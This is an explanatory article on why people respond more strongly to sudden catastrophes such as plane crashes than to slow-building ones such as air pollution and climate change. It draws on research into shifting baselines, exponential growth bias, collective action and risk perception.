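# Why the Public Reacts Differently to Slow-Building and Sudden Catastrophes, and What This Means for Collective Action on Risk

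## What makes a catastrophe slow-building or sudden?

A slow-building catastrophe is severe harm that accumulates over years or decades, with no single starting point. Examples include droughts, global warming, air pollution and the spread of diabetes. A sudden catastrophe is severe harm concentrated in hours, days or weeks, with a recognisable start, such as an earthquake, a terrorist attack or a plane crash. Slow-building catastrophes often kill more people, yet they tend to draw less alarm, money and political effort. Psychologists, economists, sociologists and political scientists have tried to explain why, and to work out when people manage to act together against slow-building harm.

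Outdoor air pollution kills far more people than plane crashes do. The Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air 2025* (2025) attributes 4.9 million deaths in 2023 to fine particles in outdoor air, which are small enough to lodge deep in the lungs. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 394 deaths on board commercial aircraft in 2025, compared with a five-year average of 198. The 2023 toll from fine particles was roughly 12,000 times the 2025 toll on board aircraft.

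Many of the people killed by air pollution are old and already ill, so counting years of life lost would narrow the gap, but at 12,000 to one, it would still be large even if it narrowed a lot. Plane deaths are also few partly because governments and airlines took earlier crashes seriously. According to IATA, the world had one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Its director credits the improvement to global standards and shared safety data.

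India faced both kinds of catastrophe in 2025. On 12 June, Air India Flight 171 crashed within a minute of leaving Ahmedabad, killing 241 people on board and others on the ground. According to the government's account in Aviation & Defence Universe (2025), accident investigators opened a formal inquiry that day. Within two days, the prime minister and home minister had visited the site, the regulator had ordered checks on Air India's Boeing 787s, and a new committee under the home ministry's top official had been given three months to recommend reforms.

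That December an opposition member of parliament, Derek O'Brien, asked the health ministry whether fine particles had caused more than 1.7 million deaths in India in 2022. The junior health minister, Prataprao Jadhav, replied that the country had "no conclusive data" tying death or disease exclusively to air pollution, whose effects also depended on diet, occupation, immunity and heredity, according to The Wire, an Indian news site. The ministry had given a similar answer to a similar question in July 2024, in *Deaths Due to Pollution in the Country*. The Wire also reported that parliament's winter session closed without a debate on the subject, for which the government blamed the opposition.

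The Indian government launched a national clean air programme in 2019 and issues health advisories to the states. Worldwide, though, fine-particle levels fell until 2020 and have barely changed since, according to WHO data in DevelopmentAid's *New SDG data shows stalled progress on air pollution and health* (2026).

### Six features that usually travel together

Plane crashes and air pollution differ in speed, but also in at least five other ways, any of which might explain why the public reacts to them differently.

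Speed of onset is how quickly harm goes from negligible to severe. Visibility is whether people can see the harm as it happens. A clear start is a date everyone can identify as the beginning. An identifiable culprit is a person, firm or government to blame. Delay is the time between the cause and the injury, and it can be long even when onset is fast. For example, a reactor accident takes hours, but the cancers it causes may take decades to appear. Certainty is how sure anyone can be that a particular cause produced a particular harm.

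A cause can be certain for a population but unprovable for any one person. WHO's *Ambient (outdoor) air pollution* (2024) attributes 68% of the deaths from outdoor pollution in 2019 to heart disease and stroke, 14% to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, 14% to lower respiratory infections and 4% to lung cancer. All of these also kill people who breathe clean air. Epidemiologists can estimate how many of these deaths less pollution would have prevented, but not which ones. Jadhav's reply relied on this uncertainty about individual deaths, since hardly any heart attack is caused "exclusively" by air pollution, just as hardly any is caused exclusively by cigarettes.

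The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argues that human brains respond best to threats that are intentional, immoral, imminent and instantaneous. In *Missing the Slow Train*, Olson (2016) adds certainty and simple causes to Gilbert's list to explain why people neglect what he calls "Slow Problems". His example is influenza, which sometimes kills more than 40,000 Americans in a year without much fuss. If terrorists killed even a few dozen people with a disease-spreading weapon, he writes, the story would dwarf all other news and set off massive government action.

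He is probably right about that, but the comparison cannot show which feature causes the stronger reaction, because the imagined attack has a villain, a date and a single cause, and flu has none of them. Earthquakes have no villain and still get enormous attention. Smoking kills slowly and without headlines, even though cigarette manufacturers are easy to name. Intent may well add to alarm, but a danger can get plenty of attention without it.

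Many hazards are fast on one feature and slow on another, which is what makes it possible to pull the features apart at all.

| Feature | Plane crash | Outdoor air pollution | Heatwave | HIV | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of onset | Minutes | Decades | Days | Decades | Weeks |
| Visibility | High | Low, apart from smog | Low; many die at home | Low for years after infection | High once hospitals fill |
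| Clear start | Yes | No | Roughly | No | Roughly |
| Identifiable culprit | Often | Many small ones | None for a single heatwave | None, though people blamed the infected | Disputed |
| Delay from cause to harm | Seconds | Years | Hours or days | About ten years without treatment | Weeks |
| Certainty in a single case | High | Very low | Low | High with a test | High with a test |

A heatwave is sudden, but it causes little visible damage. Its victims often die indoors of heart or lung failure, and the toll emerges later, when statisticians compare the number of deaths with the number in a normal summer. *Slow-onset disaster*, a glossary entry from the education-in-emergencies network INEE, covers recurring events that grow more frequent or intense, as well as steady change. By that definition, thirty years of worsening heatwaves are a slow-onset disaster, even though each heatwave is sudden.

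HIV is slow-building by nearly every measure, yet the world has made progress against it. New infections fell by 40% between 2010 and 2024, according to WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026), and AIDS-related deaths fell by 35% between 2015 and 2024, according to the United Nations' *With fewer than five years to 2030, a decisive final push*. So slow-building dangers are not always neglected. Unlike polluted air, HIV is a single virus that a blood test can find, which may have helped because patients can know what they have and organise around it.

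COVID-19 is the hardest to classify, but it seems most accurate to call it a sudden catastrophe that became a slow one. Yamori and Goltz (2021), in *Disasters without Borders*, class it with climate change as a gradual-onset disaster because it spread across the globe and had no clear phases of emergency and recovery. Yet it looked sudden at first, when hospitals in some cities filled within weeks. The harm then continued for years. WHO estimates 22.1 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) between 2020 and 2023, more than three times the official count.

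### Names for slow harm

For a long time, sociologists who studied disasters left the slow ones out by definition. Yamori and Goltz trace this to Charles Fritz, who in the early 1960s defined a disaster as "an event concentrated in time and space" that disrupts a society. The sociologists Quarantelli and Perry later defended the narrow definition and excluded droughts, famines and some epidemics, including AIDS, because putting very different things under one label muddles both theory and planning. They had a point, since an evacuation plan is little use in a drought. Critics answered that speed is relative, since an earthquake lasts seconds while a hurricane takes days to approach and strike. They also objected that researchers had drawn their concepts and policy advice mostly from fast disasters, although slow ones make up a large part of the global burden.

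Michael Glantz, who studied how societies respond to climate, used the term "creeping environmental problems" for slow, low-grade, incremental changes that accumulate, which the definition left out. His best-known case is the Aral Sea in Central Asia, which shrank over decades as farms diverted water from the rivers that fed it. Water quality, fisheries and human health declined too. In such problems, no single year's loss is large enough to force a decision, so each year's officials can reasonably leave the problem to the next year's, and the losses add up to a crisis.

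The literary scholar Rob Nixon coined "slow violence" in his 2011 book *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* to describe destruction that is gradual, delayed and out of sight. The word "violence" implies that someone is responsible, and Nixon argues that the victims are mostly poor. The geographer Thom Davies objects to "out of sight" because he worked in Freetown, Louisiana, a largely Black community surrounded by petrochemical plants, where residents watched the damage build up day by day. His objection matters for any theory of public reaction because a danger can be plain to the people living in it but invisible to those with the power to stop it. In that case, teaching the victims about the danger will not help much.

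Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins described the "predictable surprise" in a 2004 book. This is a problem that at least some people know about, that is getting worse and will probably explode into a crisis, and that leaders still fail to prioritize. Fixing it usually requires sacrifices now for a benefit that comes later. Writers have since applied the idea to Hurricane Katrina and the subprime mortgage crash. Such a problem builds slowly and ends suddenly, and leaders cannot blame their failure entirely on ignorance because somebody knew about the problem. Outdoor air pollution does not really fit the idea, because it can go on killing at the same rate indefinitely without a sudden crisis.

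### The collective action problem

Even people who see a danger clearly may have no reason to act on it alone. In a collective action problem, everyone gains if everyone contributes, but each person does better by leaving the work to others.

Suppose ten households share a valley and heat their homes with smoky stoves. A clean stove costs $100, and the cleaner air from each one is worth $20 to every household, including the buyer. If all ten buy one, each household gets $200 worth of cleaner air for $100, leaving it $100 better off than if nobody had bought one.

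If the other nine households buy new stoves, a household deciding for itself gains $180 by keeping its old stove and only $100 by joining them. If none of the others buy, it gains nothing by keeping the old stove and loses $80 by replacing it. Either way, buying leaves it $80 worse off. Ten sensible households therefore keep their smoky stoves and each forgoes $100, though none of them is ignorant or callous. A law that made everyone buy would leave all ten better off, and so would a subsidy of a little over $80 a stove, even after the households had paid for it in taxes.

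Delay makes this worse. If the health benefits arrive in twenty years, and the households value them half as much as immediate ones, each stove is worth $10 to each household. When all ten buy, each household gets $100 of benefit for $100 of cost, so by their own valuation even full cooperation leaves them no better off.

Airlines are in a different position from the households with the stoves. An airline that has a crash loses an aircraft and many customers, so it benefits from safety even if its rivals neglect it. The two cases differ in whether those who could have acted suffer the harm from inaction. The speed of the harm doesn't explain the difference, since neighbours who need a levee against a sudden flood face the same temptation as the households. Those who could reduce outdoor air pollution mostly don't suffer the harm themselves, because most of its sources are, according to WHO,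 well beyond the control of individuals.

### Four explanations, and four meanings of "reaction"

The proposed reasons for weak responses to slow-building catastrophes come down to four, and each leads one to expect something different.

People may not notice gradual change. Olson cites David Rejeski of the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, who estimates that changes slower than about 2 to 3% a year tend to go unnoticed in politics. If this is broadly right, showing people the whole trend at once should get their attention.

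Perhaps people notice a danger but have no emotional reaction to it. They can recite the death toll without feeling fear or anger. If so, more statistics would have little effect, but changing how the danger feels would have a large effect, even if the facts stayed the same.

People may be less alarmed by slow-building catastrophes because they seldom see them in the news. News organisations cover events, and a slow process rarely produces one. If this explanation is right, two dangers with equal tolls should draw different responses when one gets more coverage.

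Or perhaps, like the households in the valley, people have no incentive to act. Politicians can lack one too. Olson notes that political appointees in the US government stay for two years on average, which is far too short a time to get credit for a benefit that is decades away. If incentives are the main obstacle, even well-informed and frightened people will do too little until someone changes them.

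These explanations can all be true at once, and their importance probably varies with the danger. The first doesn't fit Delhi's smog well, because residents had noticed the problem. The Wire describes them protesting about the air and police breaking up the protests.

"Public reaction" can mean concern, which pollsters measure by asking people how worried they are, or private behaviour, such as buying an air purifier or cancelling a flight. It can also mean votes, or policy in the form of laws, budgets and enforcement. Delhi had concern without a parliamentary debate. Priest observes in *What's the Rush?* that even people who accept the existence and causes of climate change show little collective will to address it.

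Policy can also be ahead of public concern. Few passengers think about the systems that warn pilots of rising ground or the inspectors who check national aviation authorities, but both keep working between crashes. The death toll is the figure most likely to drive public concern, but it doesn't always reflect the danger. According to *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, published by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, accidents fell from 95 in 2024 to 85 in 2025 while deaths rose from 296 to 387, because a single accident killed 260 people.

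A quick official reaction can also fade. After the Ahmedabad crash, the Indian government set up a committee that was due to report within three months. In *AI crash* (AI is Air India's airline code), Sharma (2025) found no news of the report as that deadline approached. Sharma's sources said the committee had met once, on 16 June, four days after the crash.

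## Do people notice gradual change?

People often explain neglect of slow danger with the story that a frog will jump out of boiling water but stay in slowly heated water until it cooks. The story grew out of German physiology experiments of the 1860s and 1870s, which were not about politics.

In 1869 the physiologist Friedrich Goltz put frogs in water and heated it from 17.5°C to 56°C in about ten minutes. The frogs without brains stayed put. An intact frog grew uneasy at 25°C and struggled harder to get out as the water got hotter, according to an 1873 article in *Nature* quoted in Grist's *Turns out humans are not like slowly boiling frogs*.

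Heinzmann, a medical student at Jena, got a different result by heating the water far more slowly. Physiologists already knew that gradual heating could kill a motor nerve without making the muscle twitch. In *Ueber die Wirkung sehr allmäliger Aenderungen thermischer Reize auf die Empfindungsnerven* (1872), he asked whether the same was true of sensory nerves. One intact frog sat on moss in a glass basin, behind a cardboard screen, free to jump away. Over 95 minutes the water warmed from 23°C to 39°C, about a sixth of a degree a minute. The frog never moved, and by the end it was rigid from the heat.

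Many of Heinzmann's trials failed because a slammed door or a falling object could make an intact frog move, and every trial with faster heating failed. He never boiled a frog, since 39°C is only a little above human body temperature.

Biologists today reject the boiling-frog story. Frogs control their body temperature by moving, so they have to notice heat to survive in the wild, and a frog dropped into boiling water would die before it could jump. Researchers find the temperature at which a frog chooses to leave by warming it in a metal box with a lid it can easily move, a method that *Does behavioral thermal tolerance predict distribution pattern and habitat use* describes. In one such test, all the well-hydrated bullfrogs left, at about 36°C on average. The speed of heating did not affect that temperature, a finding that *Heat-Induced Hatching* also cites. The slowest heating in that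 test was about as slow as Heinzmann's, so a few frogs in a silent room may sit through it. But frogs are poor evidence about people, who can look up last century's temperatures and talk to their grandparents.

### A normal that moves

In the 1995 essay *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries*, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists mistakenly treated the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal. By the time the next generation began work, the stocks had shrunk further, and the newcomers took those smaller stocks as normal. Each scientist could correctly measure the decline since their own first year, but nobody saw the full loss, and recovery targets shrank along with the stocks.

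To correct for this, Pauly proposed treating old anecdotes as data. One came from a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, in the 1920s. Bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his nets, which was a nuisance because nobody would buy them. A scientist who started work after the tuna had gone would not have thought to ask about them.

This is a shifting baseline, the tendency to judge conditions against recent experience, so that what seems normal changes as conditions do. The shift Pauly described takes decades because it depends on people retiring. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, found a much faster one in ordinary conversation. They collected 2.18 billion tweets geolocated in the continental United States, posted by 12.8 million users between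 March 2014 and November 2016, and counted those that contained weather words.

The researchers used each county's average temperature for each week of the year in 1981–1990 as a fixed reference. They then measured how much more people tweeted about the weather when a week was unusual by that standard, and whether the increase was smaller in counties that had already had similar weeks in the previous fifteen years. The comparison was possible because some places and seasons had warmed a lot since the 1980s, while others had barely changed or had cooled. The researchers adjusted for rain, cloud, humidity, season and the number of Twitter users.

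People commented on unusual weather less as it recurred. In the coldest quarter of the sample, a week 3°C colder than the reference initially drew a burst of comment, but such weeks drew almost none after a county had experienced them for more than five years in a row. Comment on hot, humid weeks declined even faster, though that estimate is less precise. The pattern is consistent with people judging what is normal by the weather of 2 to 8 years ago, with the weather of 2 to 4 years ago counting most.

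People seem to have stopped remarking on discomfort that they still felt. The researchers measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather and found that extreme cold and humid heat both made them more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. This is evidence against the explanation that people tweeted less about the weather because they had bought better coats and air conditioners and no longer minded it.

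A moving baseline can hide slow change. Suppose a place warms by 0.05°C a year and people compare each week with the same week five years earlier. Each week will seem 0.25°C too warm. Forty years later the place will be 2°C hotter, but each week will still seem only 0.25°C too warm, because the perceived change depends on the rate of warming and how far back people compare, not on the total rise. A 0.25°C difference is also tiny compared with the ordinary variation from one year to the next.

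Moore and colleagues did a fuller version of this with 40 simulations of the American climate under high emissions. Measured against a fixed 1981–2010 baseline, warming by 2100 was very large. Measured against the moving baseline, it stayed only slightly above zero, and 26% of years were cooler than people would have expected.

The researchers limit the finding to average temperatures. Storms, floods and fires do more damage at once and may be harder to get used to. People can also stop remarking on something they still notice, just as residents of a rainy city seldom tweet about rain. The tweets are good evidence that people stop discussing warm weeks, which would make it harder to keep public attention on climate change, but they are weaker evidence that people believe nothing has changed.

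### Seeing a break that is not there

If people miss a gradual trend because they see it one small step at a time, showing them all the steps at once should help. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* and found that it does help, but that the type of graph matters.

Researchers told 799 Americans about a fictional town, Townsville, with cold winters and a lake for ice-skating. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers built the graphs in pairs with the same correlation between year and outcome. The correlations ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across the pairs, where 0 means no trend and 1 means a perfect straight line. After the researchers excluded 33 people, participants who saw the lake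 graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10, and those who saw the temperature graph rated it at 6.6.

That gap is 0.40 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a moderate effect. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the lake graph would give the higher rating about 61% of the time. The effect appeared again in a replication, in a version that added a trend line to the temperature graph, and in a version with records from five real lakes, where d was 0.49. In another experiment, people who saw either graph gave higher ratings than people who saw no climate data, and those who saw the lake graph gave the highest.

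Liu and colleagues thought frozen lakes might make a stronger impression because people saw a sudden break in the lake data. There was no break, since they had generated all the data with a constant rate of change. Yet in a further experiment with 398 people, 73% of those who saw lake graphs reported a break, compared with 56% of those who saw temperature graphs. The lake group also agreed more closely on the year of the supposed break. In both groups, people who saw a break rated the impact of climate change higher than those who saw none or were unsure. This last result is only a correlation, though, and people already worried about the climate may be more likely to see a break.

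To explain the illusion, the researchers built a Bayesian model, which gives more weight to explanations that make the observed data more likely. Here the possible explanations are the years in which a break could have happened, and the model starts by treating them all as equally likely. For each year, it calculates how probable the data would be if one rate of freezing applied before that year and another after it.

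Suppose a lake froze in 9 of 10 winters and then in 4 of the next 10. If the chance of freezing was constant, the best estimate of it is 13 in 20, or 65%, and the probability of that exact sequence of winters is 0.65¹³ × 0.35⁷, or about 2.4 in a million. If the chance was 90% in the first ten winters and 40% in the next ten, the probability is 0.9⁹ × 0.1 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶, or about 46 in a million. Two rates therefore fit about 19 times better than one. Part of that advantage arises because two adjustable numbers always fit at least as well as one. Averaging over all possible rates, instead of picking the best ones, reduces the advantage to a factor of about 6.

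Temperatures give a much weaker signal of change than records of whether a lake froze, because the model assumes that temperatures vary from year to year. A winter one degree warmer than usual is well within the normal spread, so a slow rise can be explained as noise. When the researchers set the assumed noise much lower than the real noise, the model began to detect sharper breaks in the temperatures as well. The freeze records have only two possible values, with no separate spread that could hide a change.

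The model explains where an observer who is looking for a break will place it. It compares possible breaks only with one another, not with a steady decline, so it can't show that a break is the best explanation. In the example of the twenty winters, a chance of freezing that fell slightly every year could fit as well as fixed rates before and after a break, or better, depending on which winters were frozen.

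Another reason to hesitate before calling the stronger reaction a mistake is that two graphs with the same correlation don't necessarily show equally important changes. For a freeze graph built this way to reach a correlation of 0.47, the lake's chance of freezing has to drop from about 90% to about 10% over the eighty years. Losing its skating arguably affects a town more than having its winters warm by a couple of degrees, so the lake group may have judged the impact correctly even if they were wrong about the break. Emotion probably plays some part too. When the researchers relabelled the same dots "above 29°F" and "below 29°F" instead of "did not freeze" and "froze", the wording affected ratings where the trend was unclear, but not where it was obvious.

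These ratings all come from people who were paid 40 cents to take an online survey lasting about two minutes. Liu and colleagues measured how serious climate change seemed to participants, but not whether they did anything about it or whether the impression lasted until the next day.

### Record days

A heat record is like the frozen lake in that a day either breaks the record or doesn't. People can't feel that a day has broken a record, so they learn it from the news or from other people. Records are therefore a useful test of whether people respond to the heat itself or to a memorable fact about it.

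In *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, Hyde and Albarracín (2023) matched weather-station data with a December 2022 survey of 1,605 American adults. They counted a day as a record if it was hotter than the same calendar date in every earlier year. Whether a hot day sets a record is partly luck. In Philadelphia, three days of 100°F in the first week of July would break no records, because past heatwaves fell on those dates, but in the last week of July they would break three. Two counties with equally hot summers can therefore have very different numbers of records, and the researchers used this as a natural experiment.

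People in counties with more record days were more likely to say that heat across the country had been worse than in previous years, even after the researchers adjusted for how hot the county had been. But the effect was small. Each record day moved the average answer by 0.008 points on a five-point scale, so the typical respondent, who had about seven record days, moved by about 0.06 points. The gap between Democrats and political independents was as large as the effect of sixteen record days.

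The estimated change in belief in climate change was about 0.16 percentage points per record day, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. Hyde and Albarracín suspect that sceptics can easily say the summer was hot, but that saying climate change is happening can feel like switching sides. Belief was also already fairly common, with 74% of their respondents saying that climate change was happening.

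Other research on weather and belief is mixed. Hyde and Albarracín cite a review of 73 papers in which some studies found a link but many didn't, especially those best designed to show cause and effect. Separate studies examine whether floods and fires change votes or support for climate policy.

### Growth that starts slowly

People also misjudge change that is about to become very fast. Suppose duckweed on a pond doubles in area every day and covers the whole pond on day 30. On day 29 it covers half. On day 25 it covers about 3%, and a visitor would probably say the pond was fine, even though it would be completely covered five days later.

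Exponential growth bias is the tendency to treat exponential growth as if it added the same amount each day. Psychologists have found it since the 1970s, including in an experiment with duckweed. It persists when researchers pay people for correct answers and among people who are good at mathematics.

In March 2020, COVID-19 cases in the United States were doubling about every three days. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans from the second half of that month. In one, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives imagined slower growth than liberals did, but they did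 not think there were fewer cases overall, since their guesses for the first three days were higher than liberals'.

The researchers then tried to correct the bias. In one experiment, some participants read a short reminder that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that cases were doubling every three days. Afterwards they drew more of a curve and supported social distancing more than people who hadn't read it. The reminder could have worked because it alarmed people, even if they didn't understand the mathematics.

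The remaining study deals with that problem by giving everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time. All participants then estimated the total fifteen days later, but half had to do it in three-day steps. Fifteen days is five doublings, which multiplies the starting number by 32, and the steps make that easier to see. The people who worked in steps gave final estimates 173% higher than the others did, and they supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly. Their higher estimates were not necessarily better forecasts, since an epidemic slows once people stay at home.

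The evidence that this changed political opinions is fairly thin. In each of the two experiments, a difference in support at least that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, which is decent but not strong evidence. Like Liu's experiments, these measured opinions just after the lesson. Still, the result is encouraging because earlier attempts to teach people out of the bias had mostly failed. Lammers and colleagues suggest that their participants were readier to learn because the virus was in the news and threatened them personally.

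### Local experience and wider risk

Most people see only a small part of any large danger. Moore and colleagues note that people tend to judge global temperature by their local weather, but even the continental United States covers less than 2% of the Earth's surface, so the weather in any one town is a very poor guide.

Local experience also misleads people about rare events. If serious floods hit one county in fifty each year and that risk then doubled, about two-thirds of counties would still have no serious flood over the next ten years. That may be why 66% of respondents to Hyde and Albarracín's survey said weather disasters had become more severe around the country, while only 40% said so about their own community, and both answers can be accurate. In the early weeks of an epidemic, most towns likewise have no cases yet, so people who judge by their neighbours will feel safe just when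 precautions would do the most good.

A survey in Bangladesh suggests that people may notice slow changes more clearly than sudden ones. For *Perceptions of environmental changes among a climate-vulnerable population from Bangladesh*, Freihardt (2024) interviewed the heads of 1,698 households along the Jamuna River, where the current can quickly wash away farmland and houses. Of these, 93% said that temperatures had risen over the past twenty years. The figure was the same among the 965 people who had never heard the term "climate change", so they were not just repeating what campaigners had told them.

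Respondents who said the region was getting warmer were right about the long run, since it warmed by about 0.4°C between 1951 and 2020, but wrong about the period in the question. Temperatures fell slightly between 2001 and 2020 after an unusually hot first decade. If people remembered only the last eight years of weather, many more should have said it was getting cooler. Some may have thought back over a lifetime, and others may have given the answer that older people in most places give about the weather, but the survey data aren't enough to tell which. Rainfall, which varies much more from year to year, confused people more, and 57% said the wet season had become wetter when it had not.

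People made large errors about the sudden danger, riverbank erosion. Satellite images showed that the river moved 53 metres closer to the average household in 2020, but households estimated 846 metres on average. Trouble judging distance seems to explain only part of this error, since people also overstated how far they lived from the river by a factor of nearly seven. Just 32% correctly said whether erosion had increased, decreased or stayed the same over five years, and 49% thought it had increased where it had decreased. People who had suffered from the erosion made larger errors than their neighbours, which Freihardt thinks may be because losing land or a house provokes strong emotion that distorts memory.

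## Why do some dangers frighten people more than others?

People can be equally aware of two dangers and still fear one far more. In the 1970s, Paul Slovic and other psychologists in Oregon began asking people to rate long lists of hazards to find out what the frightening ones had in common. Their approach, the psychometric paradigm, is based on the idea that researchers can predict how much people fear a hazard from how they describe it.

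Slovic and his colleagues described some of the early studies in *Rating the Risks*. They asked students, risk experts and members of two civic groups to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Each person gave the least risky item a score of 10 and rated the rest against it, so a 20 meant an item was twice as risky.

The experts' scores closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year, while everyone else's followed it only loosely. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item on the list, but the experts thought it much safer. When asked how much higher each death toll would be in a disastrous year, almost 40% of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power. An official safety study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt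 deaths, not counting cancers that would appear years later.

### Nine ratings and two factors

The researchers suspected that people cared about the kind of death as well as the number of deaths, so they asked for ratings of each hazard on nine seven-point scales. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the exercise online with 75 Americans and the same 30 hazards, and found that the order of perceived risks had hardly changed since 1978.

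The table gives their average ratings for three hazards. The last two columns show how strongly each scale correlates with two underlying factors, where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship and −1 is a perfect inverse match.

| What a rating of 7 means | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | Smoking | Match with dread | Match with unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People face the risk involuntarily | 5.1 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
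| Death or injury comes later | 4.4 | 2.2 | 5.5 | −0.18 | 0.83 |
| Those exposed don't know the risk | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Science doesn't know the risk | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 | −0.10 | 0.85 |
| Skill or care can prevent harm | 2.2 | 4.4 | 5.0 | −0.88 | −0.34 |
| The risk is old | 3.7 | 5.7 | 5.8 | −0.31 | −0.88 |
| It kills many people at once | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 0.85 | −0.18 |
| People feel dread in the gut | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
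| A mishap is certain to be fatal | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 0.67 | −0.70 |

The two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, come from factor analysis, which combines scales that rise and fall together into a few scores. Hazards that people rated as uncontrollable, for example, also tended to be ones that kill many people at once. In risk research, dread is the degree to which a hazard feels uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Unfamiliarity, which researchers usually call "unknown risk", reflects how new a hazard is, how delayed its effects are and how little is known about it. Together the two factors accounted for 84% of the variation in the average ratings.

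People dread a slow hazard less when it kills its victims one at a time, but they find it less familiar when the harm is delayed. Smoking scores low on dread even though people rate it as often fatal and well understood. Cars also score low, perhaps because drivers feel in control.

Perceived risk rose with dread, as Slovic's work would suggest, but fell with unfamiliarity. That contradicts popular accounts such as Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, which includes hard-to-understand hazards among the frightening ones. But the least understood items people rated were things like food colouring and preservatives, which few people expect to kill anyone, so the result may not apply to unfamiliar hazards that could cause a disaster.

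Greater fear also didn't always come with a greater wish for safety. Participants rated handguns the riskiest but on average thought the current risk from them was about acceptable. They wanted motor vehicles to be roughly five to eight times safer. In 1978 the hazards people thought riskiest were also the ones they most wanted to make safer, but in the newer study that link was too weak to distinguish from zero.

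This kind of study, with 30 hazards and nine overlapping scales, can't show which feature causes the fear. The averages also hide considerable disagreement between individuals. The two factors are also less universal than textbooks imply. *Public health crisis as a stress test* reports that in American surveys about COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines for each, catastrophe, dread and fatality stayed together, but lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor for half of the subjects.

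Climate change was not on the 1978 list. Mumpower, Liu and Vedlitz (2015), in *Predictors of the Perceived Risk of Climate Change and Preferred Resource Levels*, asked 1,321 American adults about six threats linked to it. Some, such as sea level rise and drought, build slowly, while others, such as wildfires and hurricanes, strike fast. Respondents rated all six so similarly that the researchers combined the answers into one score. This is some evidence against the idea that speed alone drives fear, although respondents may have been rating climate change as a whole each time.

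You and Ju (2020), in *The Outrage Effect of Personal Stake, Familiarity, Effects on Children, and Fairness*, tested eleven features of climate change on 592 South Koreans. People were more concerned if they thought climate change would affect them personally, harm children, or hurt some groups more than others, or if it was unfamiliar to them. Delay and human origin were not among the features that mattered.

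### Judging by feeling

Slovic and others later proposed that people judge how risky something is by how it feels, a mechanism called the affect heuristic. If people judge both the risks and the benefits of nuclear power by one overall feeling, learning that it is dangerous should also make it seem less useful, even though a reactor's danger doesn't affect how much electricity it produces.

People tend to assume that a risky technology has few benefits and that a beneficial one carries little risk. Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues found this pattern in 2000, and Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text that made either the risk or the benefit of each look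 high or low, and then rated everything again. Reading about high risk lowered the perceived benefit, and reading about large benefits lowered the perceived risk. One of the four predictions failed, because reading that a technology had few benefits didn't make it seem riskier.

The experiment shows that people's views of risk and benefit are connected, but it doesn't show that feelings cause the connection. Someone could reason, without any emotion, that a technology with serious dangers is probably oversold in other ways too. Efendic and colleagues make the same point about their own study and most others cited in support of the heuristic.

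In a 2001 review, "Risk as feelings", George Loewenstein, Elke Weber and colleagues argued that fear can drive behaviour directly, even against a person's own estimate of the odds, because it responds to how vividly someone can picture an outcome and hardly at all to its probability. In an experiment published the same year, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students what they would pay to avoid a hypothetical risk. To avoid losing $20, the typical student would pay $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. To avoid a painful electric shock, the figures were $7 and $10.

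If fear depends more on the outcome people picture than on its probability, a slow-building danger can grow without frightening them much more. When the yearly chance of a flood rises from 1% to 2%, the expected damage doubles, but people picture the same flood as before.

### What comes to mind

Availability means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Its best-known test on real dangers is a 1978 study in which Sarah Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked students and League of Women Voters members to estimate how many Americans died annually from each of 41 causes. They gave one group the annual number of deaths in motor vehicle accidents as a reference point.

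People generally overestimated how many Americans died from rare causes and underestimated how many died from common ones. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease did, but disease killed roughly fifteen times as many. They also thought homicide killed more people than diabetes, when diabetes killed about twice as many. They greatly overestimated deaths from tornadoes and from botulism, a rare form of food poisoning.

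Random error could explain that general pattern without availability. When people guess with a lot of error, their guesses can hardly be too low for the rarest causes or too high for the most common, so the errors push both towards the middle. The mistake about homicide and diabetes is better evidence for availability, since random error alone should not put them in the wrong order. But most people have heard of many murders through the news and of few deaths from diabetes, so the study can't separate the effect of memory from the effect of news coverage.

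Recent events may also change how people see a hazard's features. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants were much more likely than people surveyed in 1978 to describe handguns and private aviation as killing many people at once. The newer survey took place in August 2013, weeks after an Asiana Airlines crash in San Francisco and a mass shooting in Florida. The researchers suspect a connection but did not test it.

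### Dangers learned from experience

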